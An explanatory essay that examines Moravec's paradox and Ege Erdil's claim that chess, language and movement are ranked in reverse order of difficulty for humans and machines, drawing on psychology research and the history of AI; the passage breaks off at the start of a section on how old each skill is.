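# Why chess seems harder than language and language harder than movement, and how this misleads expectations of AI

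## The claim and what "harder" means in it

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning tasks people find hard, such as playing board games, have been comparatively easy to program into computers, while seeing and moving, which people do without trouble, have been very hard. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote about it from the 1970s on. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (December 2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, applied the idea to chess, language and muscle control. He wrote that people naively rank chess as the hardest of the three, language second and muscle control the easiest, and that the truth is "the exact opposite".

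Erdil argues that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for a very long time, since animals that did them better left more offspring. Language is recent by comparison, and chess is far too new for selection to have affected it. The brain therefore has superb methods for movement, less polished ones for language and makeshift ones for chess, so an engineer who wants to match the brain has the most work to do on movement. Erdil thinks people miss this because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers stand above the median person. Almost everyone moves about equally well, so movement looks trivial and chess looks formidable.

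Erdil makes three claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The first is that people rank the tasks this way, which a survey could test, but he cites none. The second is that they do so because of the differences between performers, which is a question for psychologists. People might instead rank walking as easy because it takes no conscious effort, in which case his explanation would be wrong but his ranking could still be right. The third is that the true order is the reverse, which depends on what engineers have had to do to build the machines. Erdil acknowledged that he had little evidence and called the whole picture speculative.

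### What the three tasks cover

"Chess" here means choosing the moves. Picking up the pieces counts as movement, at the other end of the ranking. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) already drew this distinction, using the example of two desk-sized computers built at Carnegie Mellon. They played at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, but someone had to type in the opponent's moves. To find and move ordinary chess pieces, the robotics of the time could offer only a complex and unreliable machine.

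Language here means understanding and producing speech or text, and speech is the bigger task. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, described the stages of hearing. A voice shakes the air, the air moves the eardrum, and the brain converts the waves into parts of words and then into something that represents a sentence. He thought the hard problem that remained was explaining what happens next. A machine that receives typed text can skip the early stages. This difference already showed in the 1970s. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) reported that some programs understood typed English sentences with restricted grammar and vocabulary, while others interpreted spoken commands, but only from a vocabulary of a hundred words. Talking also requires a good deal of muscle control to move the tongue and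 lips, which a chatbot that exchanges text with its user doesn't need.

The phrase "muscle control" makes the task sound smaller than it is. An electric motor can do the equivalent of contracting a muscle, but the task in the ranking is moving a body under guidance from the senses, from walking to handling objects. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a short section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) described what this took in the late 1960s, when he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to make a robot that could build with children's blocks. They needed a mechanical hand with pressure and touch sensors in its fingertips, and programs that could find the edges of the blocks in a television picture and recognise the hand. Vision proved unreliable, so the team added programs that used touch to check whether things were where they seemed to be. They then added others to steer the hand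 around obstacles, plan the building, and check after each step that it had gone as planned. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs. Stacking blocks also called for some common sense, since the robot must not take a block for its tower out of the tower itself.

The ranking also doesn't specify a level of performance. A beginner can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and play badly. People who call chess hard are presumably thinking of playing it well, while people who call language easy are thinking of conversation rather than writing a good novel. The level chosen can change the date when machines count as successful by decades. By the time of Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), chess programs had long played like good amateurs, but the Carnegie Mellon machines reached grandmaster level only around 1990.

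### Three meanings of "harder"

Erdil opens with two examples that show why "harder" needs to be split into separate meanings. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads and easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at picking out the cats until the 2010s.

Perceived difficulty is how hard people judge a task to be. By this measure, the multiplication is much harder than the other task, and people are right to say so. The school method requires a hundred products of single digits, and a person has to remember the partial results while adding them up.

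The gap between typical and best performers is a separate quantity, the performance spread. Most people would never finish the multiplication, but a few trained mental calculators would. Almost everyone is about equally good at finding cats.

Machine difficulty is the computation, data and engineering work needed to make a machine do a task at human level. By this measure, recognizing a cat is harder than multiplication, the reverse of the order for people. A programmer can write down the rule for multiplication in a few lines, but nobody has managed to write down a rule for recognizing cats. A computer receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, a million for a good-quality picture according to *Robots That Rove* (Moravec, 1984), and nothing in the grid marks where an animal begins. The programs that eventually succeeded had to learn from large collections of examples.

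Moravec thought people are bad at arithmetic, even though it requires so little computation, because of how their brains are wired. He calculated that one hundred-millionth of the neurons in a human brain, reconnected as an adding circuit, could sum a thousand numbers per second. By contrast, William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. His result, published in 1873, was the longest calculation of pi ever done by hand. Moravec compared this with a new computer that calculated more than a billion digits during a few months of testing in 1989.

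Of the three meanings, "the exact opposite" can be true only of machine difficulty. It is false of perceived difficulty, because if people judge chess to be harder than talking, then in that sense it is harder, whatever is true of machines. It is also false of performance spread, because Erdil's explanation needs a wide spread in chess and a narrow one in movement. For machine difficulty, the claim is testable. If it is true, building a machine that matches people at language should be harder than building one that matches them at chess, and matching them at movement should be hardest.

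The test is messy because the tasks may rank differently by computation, data and engineering work. A task might need little computation but require examples that nobody has collected. Dates of success are also an imperfect guide, because they depend on what researchers chose to work on and what data was available. Erdil expects machines to take over a task earlier if evolution has done little to optimise it, and also if developers can train a system on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. On his view, a machine's early success at a task could therefore have either cause.

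In 1991, Moravec tried to put machine difficulty on a single scale. He judged the average computer of the day to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess and theorem-proving, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. These figures are rough, since he estimated the computing power behind human perception from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and extrapolated from there to the whole brain. Still, the scale puts numbers on machine difficulty, with chess well below movement in difficulty and language not rated separately.

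The claim that the order of difficulty is fully reversed for AI covers only chess, language and movement. Erdil's essay starts from the weaker observation that difficulty for humans "at best weakly correlates" with difficulty for AI, and towards the end he rejects the view that the two are unrelated. He thinks brains and artificial neural networks work on similar principles, so we should expect them to struggle with similar things, and that the slow pace and peculiar priorities of natural selection have obscured the resemblance.

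### How the idea reached its present form

The observation is older than the book that made it famous. In 1976 Moravec, then at Stanford, wrote that the most difficult tasks to automate were those "that humans do most naturally", and named seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning. He blamed the hardware, which he thought was a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the nervous system at tasks the nervous system is specially wired for. He knew the problem first-hand from the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. The Cart moved one metre at a time, and the large computer that steered it needed about 15 minutes of calculation before each metre, so crossing a room took five hours. By 1984 Moravec had sorted human abilities into three layers by age. Sensing and muscle control were the oldest, common sense was much younger, and deep thinking was a recent "parlor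 trick" that a few people learn against their natures.

Allen Newell had been writing reasoning programs since the 1950s. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, Newell (1983) called it a myth that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that recognition, which people share with other animals, was very difficult.

Minsky sided with Moravec after the trouble with the blocks, concluding that many everyday problems were much more complicated than the puzzles and games that adults consider hard. He suggested that this surprises people because "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

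The standard wording comes from Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to bring a computer up to an adult's level at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed the difference to how long ago each skill evolved. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes and disputes both passages in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, arguing that nobody has tested the pattern on a fair sample of tasks.

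In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, set out to build machines that sensed and acted without reasoning. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), he remarked that early AI researchers had taken intelligence to be "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess, and had not counted telling a coffee cup from a chair or walking on two legs. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

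Erdil added two things to this. The first is a measurable reason for the surprise, which is the gap between the median person and the best at equal training time. Erdil proposed using this gap as one signal among many of which tasks machines will take over first. Earlier writers had come close to this idea. Moravec thought people fail to appreciate their skill at seeing and moving because all humans and most animals share it. Minsky had argued that anyone who can follow an ordinary conversation already has most of what a genius has.

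He also put language in the middle. Earlier writers had mostly placed it with vision, among the hardest tasks for computers. In 1978 Moravec listed it with seeing, hearing and common sense among the things computers did worst. Two decades later, the psychologists Alison Gopnik, Andrew Meltzoff and Patricia Kuhl still wrote in *What Children Learn About Language*, a chapter of *The Scientist in the Crib* (1999), that no computer could understand a conversation, which every three-year-old can do. By then, companies and governments had spent billions of dollars on speech technology over fifty years.

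When Erdil wrote in December 2024, chatbots were fluent in English and no robot could do a plumber's work. Erdil found this unsurprising because language is a new skill in evolutionary terms. But ChatGPT had been out for two years, and it was already clear that AI had learned chess first, then language, with movement still to come. Any explanation he offered would have had to fit that order.

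## Judging difficulty by how much people differ

Erdil argues that the ranking feels right because we judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers surpass the typical person or ourselves. He doesn't explain why language would seem harder than movement when nearly everyone walks and talks well. Presumably people notice differences in vocabulary and eloquence more than differences in gait.

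Erdil's own example compares metabolism with mathematics. He wouldn't expect genes to make one person's metabolism ten times as energy-efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one person ten times as productive in mathematical research. Metabolism isn't a task people attempt, so the example shows what small differences between people are, but not that people mistake small differences for ease.

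Under this explanation, people could judge difficulty by comparing the best performers with either the median person or themselves. With the first comparison, a grandmaster and a beginner should agree about how hard chess is. With the second, the grandmaster should find chess easy and the beginner should find it hard.

Erdil also describes the tasks that look easy as having low variance, which isn't quite the same as a small gap between the median and the best. Suppose ten people take two tests, each marked out of ten. On the first, nine people score 9 and one scores 1. On the second, nine score 1 and one scores 9. The variance is 5.76 on both, but people would surely call the second test harder, and only on that test does the median person score below the best.

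The gap between the median person and the best can't fully explain how people judge difficulty either. Nobody can repeat a million random digits after hearing them once, so there is no gap, yet no one would call the task easy. So people must also be judging by how many others can do a task at all.

### Inferring difficulty from other people's success

Attribution theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events, including successes and failures. In *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, Weiner and Kukla (1970) gave 76 psychology students a series of cases to explain. For each case, the students learned only what percentage of a group had succeeded at a task, from 1% to 99%, and whether one particular person had succeeded or failed. They then rated how far the result was due to that person's ability or effort. The students gave more credit for success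 when fewer people had managed the task, and more blame for failure when more people had managed it.

Weiner and Kukla treated the percentage as the difficulty of the task, but they didn't ask the students how hard the tasks were. The experiment therefore shows that people use success rates to explain results, and we have to infer that they also use them to judge how hard a task is. Weiner and Kukla also admitted that the set-up was somewhat contrived, because it pushed the students to rely on the percentages.

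Still, the result fits the way people think about chess. People don't admire a healthy adult for walking across a room, but they see winning a chess tournament as proof of a remarkable mind. *An Attributional Approach for Educational Psychology* (Weiner, 1976) lists the four causes that people most often give for a result: ability, effort, luck and the difficulty of the task. It adds that we tend to think someone is very able if they succeed where everyone else fails. If so, people may think that chess is hard and that good players are clever for the same reason, which is that few people play it well.

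In *The Differentiation of the Concepts of Difficulty and Ability*, Nicholls and Miller (1983) found that children first use "hard" to mean "hard for me". Children later judge difficulty by features of the task itself, such as the number of pieces in a jigsaw puzzle, and only after that by how other people perform, which Nicholls and Miller called normative difficulty. Erdil's comparison of the median person with the best is normative in this sense, while comparing oneself with the best is closer to "hard for me".

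The jigsaw puzzle suggests an explanation that Erdil leaves out. Chess has 32 pieces of six kinds, a page of rules and shelves of books about openings, whereas walking has no visible parts to count. An adult could conclude from this that chess is harder without thinking about other players.

Erdil's explanation also requires people to know roughly how skills are distributed, and they seem to. In *People believe that they are prototypically good or bad*, Roy, Liersch and Broomell (2013) asked 55 American students how good most people are at each of ten skills. For tying shoes, 78% answered that most people are good and a minority very bad. For martial arts, 47% answered that most people are bad and a minority very good, and another third answered that people are either very good or very bad. These answers fit the pattern of the students' self-ratings fairly well, although Roy and colleagues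 didn't test anyone's skill. A second study, with 32 American and 21 South African students, gave much the same results.

Tying shoes and martial arts both require muscle control, but they came out at opposite ends of the list. If people judge difficulty by how many others do well, they should find some movements very easy and others very hard. The item closest to language was public speaking, where 58% of the students thought most people are OK, with some very good and some very bad.

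### Ratings of chess, cycling and jokes

Erdil asserts the ranking of chess, language and movement and doesn't measure it. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, came close to measuring it while repeating an experiment that the psychologist Justin Kruger had published in 1999. They asked American online workers to rate the difficulty of eight skills from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very difficult). One group of 240 people saw only the name of each skill. Two other groups, of about 225 people each, saw an easier or a harder version. The average ratings for the four skills closest to Erdil's three tasks were:

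| Skill | Name only | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding a bicycle | 4.14 | 3.88 (ten minutes on a flat road) | 7.85 (an hour uphill) |
| Telling jokes | 6.10 | 4.64 (to one person you know well) | 7.67 (to a comedy club audience) |
| Juggling | 7.64 | 6.07 (two balls) | 7.81 (four balls) |
| Playing chess | 7.74 | 6.71 (beating a computer in beginners' mode) | 8.34 (beating it in advanced mode) |

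If cycling stands for movement and telling jokes for language, the ratings in the "name only" column are in the order that Erdil expects. But juggling is muscle control too, and people rated it almost exactly as hard as chess. Telling jokes is also a poor substitute for conversation. Neither conversation nor walking was among the eight skills. The ratings also depend heavily on the level of performance. People thought that cycling uphill for an hour was harder than beating a computer at chess in beginners' mode.

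To measure difficulty, Kruger asked 39 people how skilled they were at each activity and reversed the scale, so that low skill counted as high difficulty. This assumes that a task is hard to the extent that the person rating it is bad at it, which is close to one of Erdil's two comparisons. Korbmacher and colleagues asked about difficulty directly and got nearly the same order, with only neighbours on the list, such as chess and juggling, changing places. Their participants also tended to place themselves lower relative to others on the skills they rated as harder, with a correlation of −0.85 across the eight skills.

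Saving money doesn't fit this pattern. People rated its difficulty at 6.63, higher than telling jokes, but on average they thought they were better at it than 63% of other people. Saving may seem hard because it takes self-denial, regardless of how much other people save.

### A chess match and a marathon

How much wider is the spread in chess than in movement? Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, which runs from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion according to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page by a research group that studies the future of AI. The gap between two ratings gives the average score that the weaker player can expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

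expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

A casual player rated 1,200 is 1,600 points below the champion. The casual player's expected score is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(1,600/400)), or about 0.0001, which is equivalent to about one win in ten thousand games.

The best marathon runners cover the 42 kilometres in about two hours. Someone who walks the whole way at 4.7 kilometres per hour takes nine hours, or 4.5 times as long. The gap is smaller over shorter distances. AI Impacts estimates that the fastest runners are twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. The difference between a factor of ten thousand for chess and 4.5 for the marathon seems to strongly confirm Erdil's account.

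But the chess figure counts wins, while the marathon figure compares times. If we counted wins in the marathon too, the walker would lose all ten thousand races unless the champion dropped out, so the marathon would be at least as one-sided as the chess match. Dividing one chess rating by the other would be meaningless, because the Elo formula uses only the difference between them. The ratio of 2,800 to 1,200 is 2.3, which would make the spread in chess look narrower than in the marathon, but adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would lower the ratio to 1.7 without changing any expected scores.

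Chess also differs from everyday walking because a player's result depends on the opponent. If everyone improved by the same amount, the casual player in the example would still lose. A walker only has to get across the room, and nearly everyone does. When almost everyone gets full marks, a test can't show how much they differ, which psychologists call a ceiling effect. On a tightrope or an icy slope, the differences between walkers would soon appear. Conversation has a similar ceiling, because most exchanges, such as ordering a coffee, require little of what a skilled speaker can do.

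Chess would look easy too if we set the standard this low, for instance at finishing a game without an illegal move. So part of the difference in spread comes from how we score each task, and would exist even if people's underlying abilities varied equally in all three.

### Measurements of the human range

The psychologist David Wechsler tried to put human differences of all kinds on one scale. For his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*, he collected about ninety studies, the largest covering nearly 100,000 people. For each trait, he imagined ranking a thousand people, left out the highest and the lowest, and divided the highest remaining value by the lowest. According to William Stephenson's review of the book, the ratio was 1.04 for body temperature, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.30 for IQ, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a hard learning task.

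Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we usually believe. Stephenson noticed that the ratios tended to grow with the complexity of the ability. This partly supports Erdil, since people differed less in jumping than in learning. But sorting cards, a quick task for the eyes and hands, had a wider range than IQ.

These ratios also depend on the units. Even body temperature gives a different ratio in Fahrenheit than in Celsius. Stephenson accepted Wechsler's figures for physical traits but doubted those for mental ones. His counterexample was the intelligence test that about 400 students took each year as part of University College London's entrance examination. At the same two ranks, the scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. The test had a time limit for each question, and the weakest candidates rarely finished one in time. Stephenson thought that a test with more questions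 would raise the ratio, and that with a wide enough range of people it could reach the hundreds.

AI Impacts collected examples of larger gaps in intellectual work. William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These people had all chosen their field, so the gap between the best of them and the general public is presumably wider.

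Another way to measure the human range is by how long machines take to cross it. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and that the equivalent progress in backgammon took about two. Years are useful because they are the same unit for every task, but the number of years also depends on how fast computers were improving and how many people were working on the problem.

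Even if we could measure perfectly how much people differ at a task, we might learn little about how hard the task is for a machine. AI Impacts points out that each generation is born with new harmful mutations, so we should expect people to differ in mental ability no matter how hard a brain is to design. Breaking a random part of a machine will often make it work worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design.

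### Unequal practice

Differences in practice are another reason for caution about these comparisons. By age 30, most people have walked and talked almost every day for 28 years. Most have played only a few games of chess, while the best players have usually trained since childhood. A reader of Grace's post objected that the best players might just be much better trained, and suggested that people may pick games like chess for competition because training helps so much. In that case, the wide spread in chess skill would mostly reflect how much people have practised.

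We can't settle this with Wechsler's figures, because he measured what people could do at the time and called it their "capacity". The psychologist Eric Turkheimer criticised the word in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*. He argued that a car boot's capacity is the number of suitcases it can hold, and that Wechsler had in effect counted the suitcases already in it.

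Erdil's explanation of the illusion holds even if people have practiced unequal amounts. People see champions crush beginners and conclude that chess is hard, whether the champions are strong because of talent or training. But Erdil also wants to use the spread in ability as a sign of how much natural selection has worked on a skill, and there differences in practice matter a great deal. He therefore adds the condition that training time should be equal, which ordinary impressions of chess and walking come nowhere near meeting.

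Playing the violin and gymnastics both depend on muscle control, yet the best performers are so far ahead of the median person that most of us couldn't reach their level with any amount of training. People call both hard, as we would expect if they judge difficulty by that gap. Erdil could reply that these skills are new, while walking and running are ancient. That seems reasonable, but then "muscle control" in the ranking can cover only the movements that nearly everyone learns. Nearly everyone also practises those for a lifetime, so it is hard to tell whether people differ little in them because the skills are old or because everyone has had so much practice.

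To separate the two, we would need a new skill that everyone practises, and school mathematics is a candidate. Most people in rich countries have to study it for ten years or more, yet their ability still varies widely and many of them call it hard, which supports Erdil. But they still get much less practice at mathematics than at language. One hour of mathematics on each of 180 school days a year adds up to about 2,000 hours over eleven years. A child who spends three hours a day talking and listening reaches that total in less than two years.

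## Effort, awareness and early learning

Long practice also changes how hard a skill feels. Walking takes a healthy adult almost no effort, while chess takes concentration, and people may judge difficulty by this feeling of effort. Unlike Erdil's explanation, this one doesn't require them to know how the best performers compare with the median person.

### How practice removes the effort

Psychologists call a skill automatic when it runs without attention. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, recorded how a task becomes automatic. Before each trial, four people memorised four consonants, then looked for any of them in a rapid series of 20 displays, each showing two letters for a fifth of a second. For two of the people, the target letters always came from the first half of the alphabet and the letters to ignore from the second half. For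 the other two, the halves were swapped.

Participants spotted just over half of the targets at first and about 90% after 1,500 trials, with fewer false alarms and faster responses. They said that for the first 600 trials or so, they had to keep rehearsing the four letters, which took a lot of attention. Later, they said, they only glanced at the letters beforehand and weren't aware of rehearsing anything.

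Shiffrin and Schneider then swapped the two halves of the alphabet. All four people knew about the swap, but they did worse than they had as beginners. They needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time. ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* describes a similar case outside the laboratory. Destin, an expert cyclist, needed eight months of daily practice to ride a bicycle whose front wheel turned the opposite way to the handlebars. By then he could no longer ride a normal bicycle, but he recovered that skill in 15 minutes.

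The search became automatic because each letter always had the same role. In other experiments, the same letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People kept searching slowly, and each extra letter made the task harder. This may partly explain why chess stays effortful. A bishop worth capturing in one position may be bait in the next, so a player has to keep checking. In walking, much the same shift of weight works for nearly every step on level ground.

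Tasks with letters on a screen are very different from walking, but *Automatic and Control Processing and Attention*, by Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin, describes the same change in people learning to type or play tennis. Beginners must attend to each movement, and they are slow and make many mistakes. In a survey of typists, *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*, those who rated themselves as better also reported paying less attention to their fingers and the keyboard.

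### Skills that people can't describe

People also can't observe how they perform many of their skills. Fielders trying to catch a high ball decide whether to run forwards or backwards by controlling how the angle of their gaze changes as they watch the ball. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) found that most people couldn't describe what happens to that angle during a catch.

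The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, meaning things we know but can't put into words. His examples in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) include riding a bicycle and recognising a face. A cyclist can be completely wrong about how to stay upright and still ride well. We can pick out a friend at a glance, even though any description we could give would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time built up likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 facial features, and even then the picture was only one clue among others.

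A person who can't see the steps in a task may assume it has few. Minsky thought this was why common sense seems simple. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, he guessed that anticipating and planning involve thousands or even millions of small processes that are hidden from us. After building their block-stacking robot, he and Papert wondered whether even a thousand small skills would be enough for a child to fill a pail with sand.

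The skills people can't explain usually take little effort, but some take a lot. Polanyi gives the example of a downhill skier, who concentrates hard on how he moves his whole body and yet can't explain how he stays upright. People will call skiing down a steep slope difficult if they judge by effort, and simple if they judge by the number of steps they can see. Presumably most would call it difficult, so effort seems to matter more.

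One advantage of lack of insight as an explanation is that it also helps explain why some tasks are hard for machines. Programmers can't write down steps that nobody can describe. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), an essay by Physical Intelligence, a company that trains neural networks to control robots, makes this argument and extends it to systems that learn from text. People don't post instructions online for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how to do it and nobody knows how to explain it. Lack of insight could therefore make a task look easy and also make it hard to automate. A small gap between the median person and the best doesn't make a task hard to program, so Erdil needs natural selection to connect that gap to machine difficulty.

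### A hundred falls a day

Adults have also forgotten how much work it took to learn to walk. Adolph and colleagues (2012) measured this in *How Do You Learn to Walk?* by filming infants at play. Earlier researchers had mostly watched infants cross a laboratory mat in a straight line. Jarrett (2012) reports in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?* that the team filmed 151 infants for an hour each in a playroom, with a caregiver present. The infants moved for only about a third of the time, in short bursts, but averaged 2,368 steps, 17 falls and 701 metres an hour.

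At this rate, a toddler would take 14,000 steps and fall 100 times in six hours, about half of a waking day. Over six months, that would be about two and a half million steps and 18,000 falls. An adult who lost a hundred games of chess a day for six months would probably not think chess was easy. The daily totals assume that an hour in a room full of toys is typical, which it may not be. But the infants didn't need encouragement. According to an account of the research in Popular Science, they took even more steps, about 4,000 an hour, when the caregiver wasn't playing with them.

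Hardly anyone remembers learning to walk, but that probably isn't why walking seems easy, because skills that people remember learning can seem easy too. Many adults can remember falling off a bicycle as a child, yet cycling was rated by far the easiest of the four skills in the table of ratings by Korbmacher and colleagues. Parents also see their children fall over repeatedly and don't conclude that walking is difficult.

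People don't seem to think that early abilities come without learning, either. *Is Empiricism Innate?* found that adults in the United States and India believe that basic abilities to perceive and think take years to emerge and are mostly learned. Children, psychologists and neuroscientists believed this too. They believed it even of abilities that, according to other research, appear much earlier. So people can believe that a skill took years to learn and still find it easy now. They seem to judge its difficulty by how much effort it takes today.

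### What people think is easy to explain

People also overestimate how well they understand familiar things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, their participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings were lower. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

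One likely reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts work. The same confusion could make walking seem simple, because people are expert at using their own legs, although Rozenblit and Keil tested mostly gadgets and natural phenomena. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) point out that both bicycle riders and designers struggle to explain in any depth what keeps a bicycle stable, since much of the design came from trial and error.

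In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) asked 317 Americans whether science could one day fully explain each of 46 mental abilities and experiences, including reaching for objects, using language and falling in love. About 50 people also rated each item on one further feature, such as how complex it was. People were more doubtful about an item if it involved an inner experience that only the person having it can know (a correlation of −0.67) or if people have conscious control over it (−0.39). Complexity was almost unrelated to their doubt (−0.06).

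In a follow-up, whether most people have the ability also made almost no difference (−0.07). This counts against the spread account if people judge what science can explain in the same way as they judge what is hard, but they might not. Someone who thinks science can explain reaching for a cup will probably also expect engineers to build a machine that does it, but Gottlieb and Lombrozo didn't ask about machines.

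### Why chess stood for intelligence

Juggling gets about the same difficulty rating as chess, but it never became a symbol of intelligence. Chess had that reputation long before computers. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) traces it through writers such as Goethe and Benjamin Franklin, who used the game as a metaphor for much of human life, and through the Mechanical Turk of 1770. The Turk was a supposed chess automaton with a human player hidden inside, and it toured for 84 years and beat Napoleon.

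A history by the Computer History Museum attributes the prestige of chess to a Western tradition, going back to Aristotle, that ranks logic and mathematics above bodily and social skills. If reason separates people from animals, a game of pure reasoning looks like the height of human ability, and walking seems unremarkable because animals do it too. On this account, the ranking is partly cultural, and people raised in another tradition might not share it.

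The founders of AI adopted this view. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were writing a chess program, called chess the intellectual game par excellence. In a sentence that Ensmenger quotes, they wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They considered that a machine might play excellent chess by methods quite unlike a person's, as a wheel differs from a leg, but they saw no prospect of such a machine.

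Researchers also had practical reasons for choosing chess. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, noted in 1950 that both the moves and the goal are sharply defined. A position fits on an eight-by-eight grid, which suits a digital computer. Shannon added that people generally think chess requires thinking, so a chess machine would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Researchers therefore tested intelligence with a task that was unusually convenient for computers, unlike everyday tasks such as washing dishes, whose rules and goal nobody could have defined as precisely.

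People were in awe of good players partly because they didn't know how the players did it. In a 1962 paper, Simon and a co-author remarked that grandmasters seem like prodigies to people who struggle to remember their own telephone numbers. They argued that the players actually relied on a highly selective search using rules of thumb, which didn't need extraordinary memory or insight. Not knowing how a skill works thus seems to make us think it is simple if we have it ourselves and brilliant if only others do.

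### Juggling, faces and mental arithmetic

The effort account and the spread account usually lead to the same predictions, because the skills that everyone practises from infancy also feel effortless, and people seem to differ little at them. To choose between the accounts, we need skills that feel effortless but at which people seem to differ widely, or skills that take effort but at which people seem to differ little.

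Mental arithmetic helps separate the effort account from the spread account. Most adults who went to school can multiply 48 by 7 in their heads if they have a minute, so people differ little in whether they succeed. It still feels like work, and many people would call it harder than recognising a neighbour, as the effort account predicts. A defender of the spread account could reply that people differ widely in speed, but they also differ widely in how fast they can run, and running doesn't seem hard for that reason.

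People differ a good deal at recognising faces, and a few can't recognise even their own family. Yet it seems easy to almost everyone, because they do it at once and without trying. The idea that a task seems hard when people vary widely in their ability at it can explain this only if people don't know about the differences, which may well be true.

Juggling and walking both use muscle control, but they feel very different to a beginner. The effort account explains juggling's high difficulty rating without a special rule about ancient and modern movements, because most people have never practised juggling. Asking jugglers would test this explanation. If they judge by their own effort, they should call juggling three balls easy. If they compare the median person with the best, they should call it hard, since they know that most people can't do it.

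Effort can't fully explain how hard people think tasks are, because they also judge tasks they have never tried. Someone who has never held a violin still thinks it is hard to play well, and must have learned that from other people's failures or the instrument's reputation. People probably judge everyday tasks by their own effort and other tasks by how often others succeed. Walking would then seem easiest because it feels effortless, and chess would seem hardest mainly because few people play it well and it is prestigious.

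### Language in the middle

Neither account easily explains why language seems harder than movement. Conversation feels about as effortless as walking, and children learn to talk at much the same age as they learn to walk, so judged by effort or early learning, the two should seem equally hard. In *Maturationally Natural Cognition, Radically Counter-Intuitive Science, and the Theory-Ladenness of Perception* (2014), the philosopher Robert McCauley separates slow, deliberate thinking from the fast, automatic abilities that emerge in any normal childhood and don't depend on anything particular to one culture. Speech fits the description of a fast ability, but writing an essay takes years of schooling and remains hard work for most adults.

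People also remember the effort of learning foreign languages. A Finn finds Finnish easy, but an English speaker who starts learning it at 30 has to think about every ending, much like the beginners at typing and tennis. People who struggled with French at school may well be thinking of that when they say language is difficult.

Awareness better explains why language seems harder than movement but easier than chess. Speakers know what they want to say, and they sometimes search for a word or rephrase a sentence, so they are aware of part of the work. They don't notice how they apply the grammar or move their tongues. Polanyi suggested repeating the word "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and to the movements of the lips and tongue. The meaning fades, because in normal speech we attend to what a word means and only rely on the sounds and movements. Chess players consciously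 weigh many of their moves, while people are unaware of almost everything they do to walk.

This order matches the ranking, but language's place in it depends on which kind of language people imagine. Asking a stranger for directions would probably rank next to walking, and writing a good speech might rank close to chess. Language's middle position may be just an average of the two.

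## Why the evolutionary order runs the other way

People think chess is harder than language and language is harder than movement, but movement appeared first, then language, then chess. Erdil thinks that how hard a skill is for machines depends on how long and how strongly natural selection has acted on it. The length of time is easier to estimate than the strength of selection, although nerves, muscles and speech leave few fossils.

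### How old each skill is

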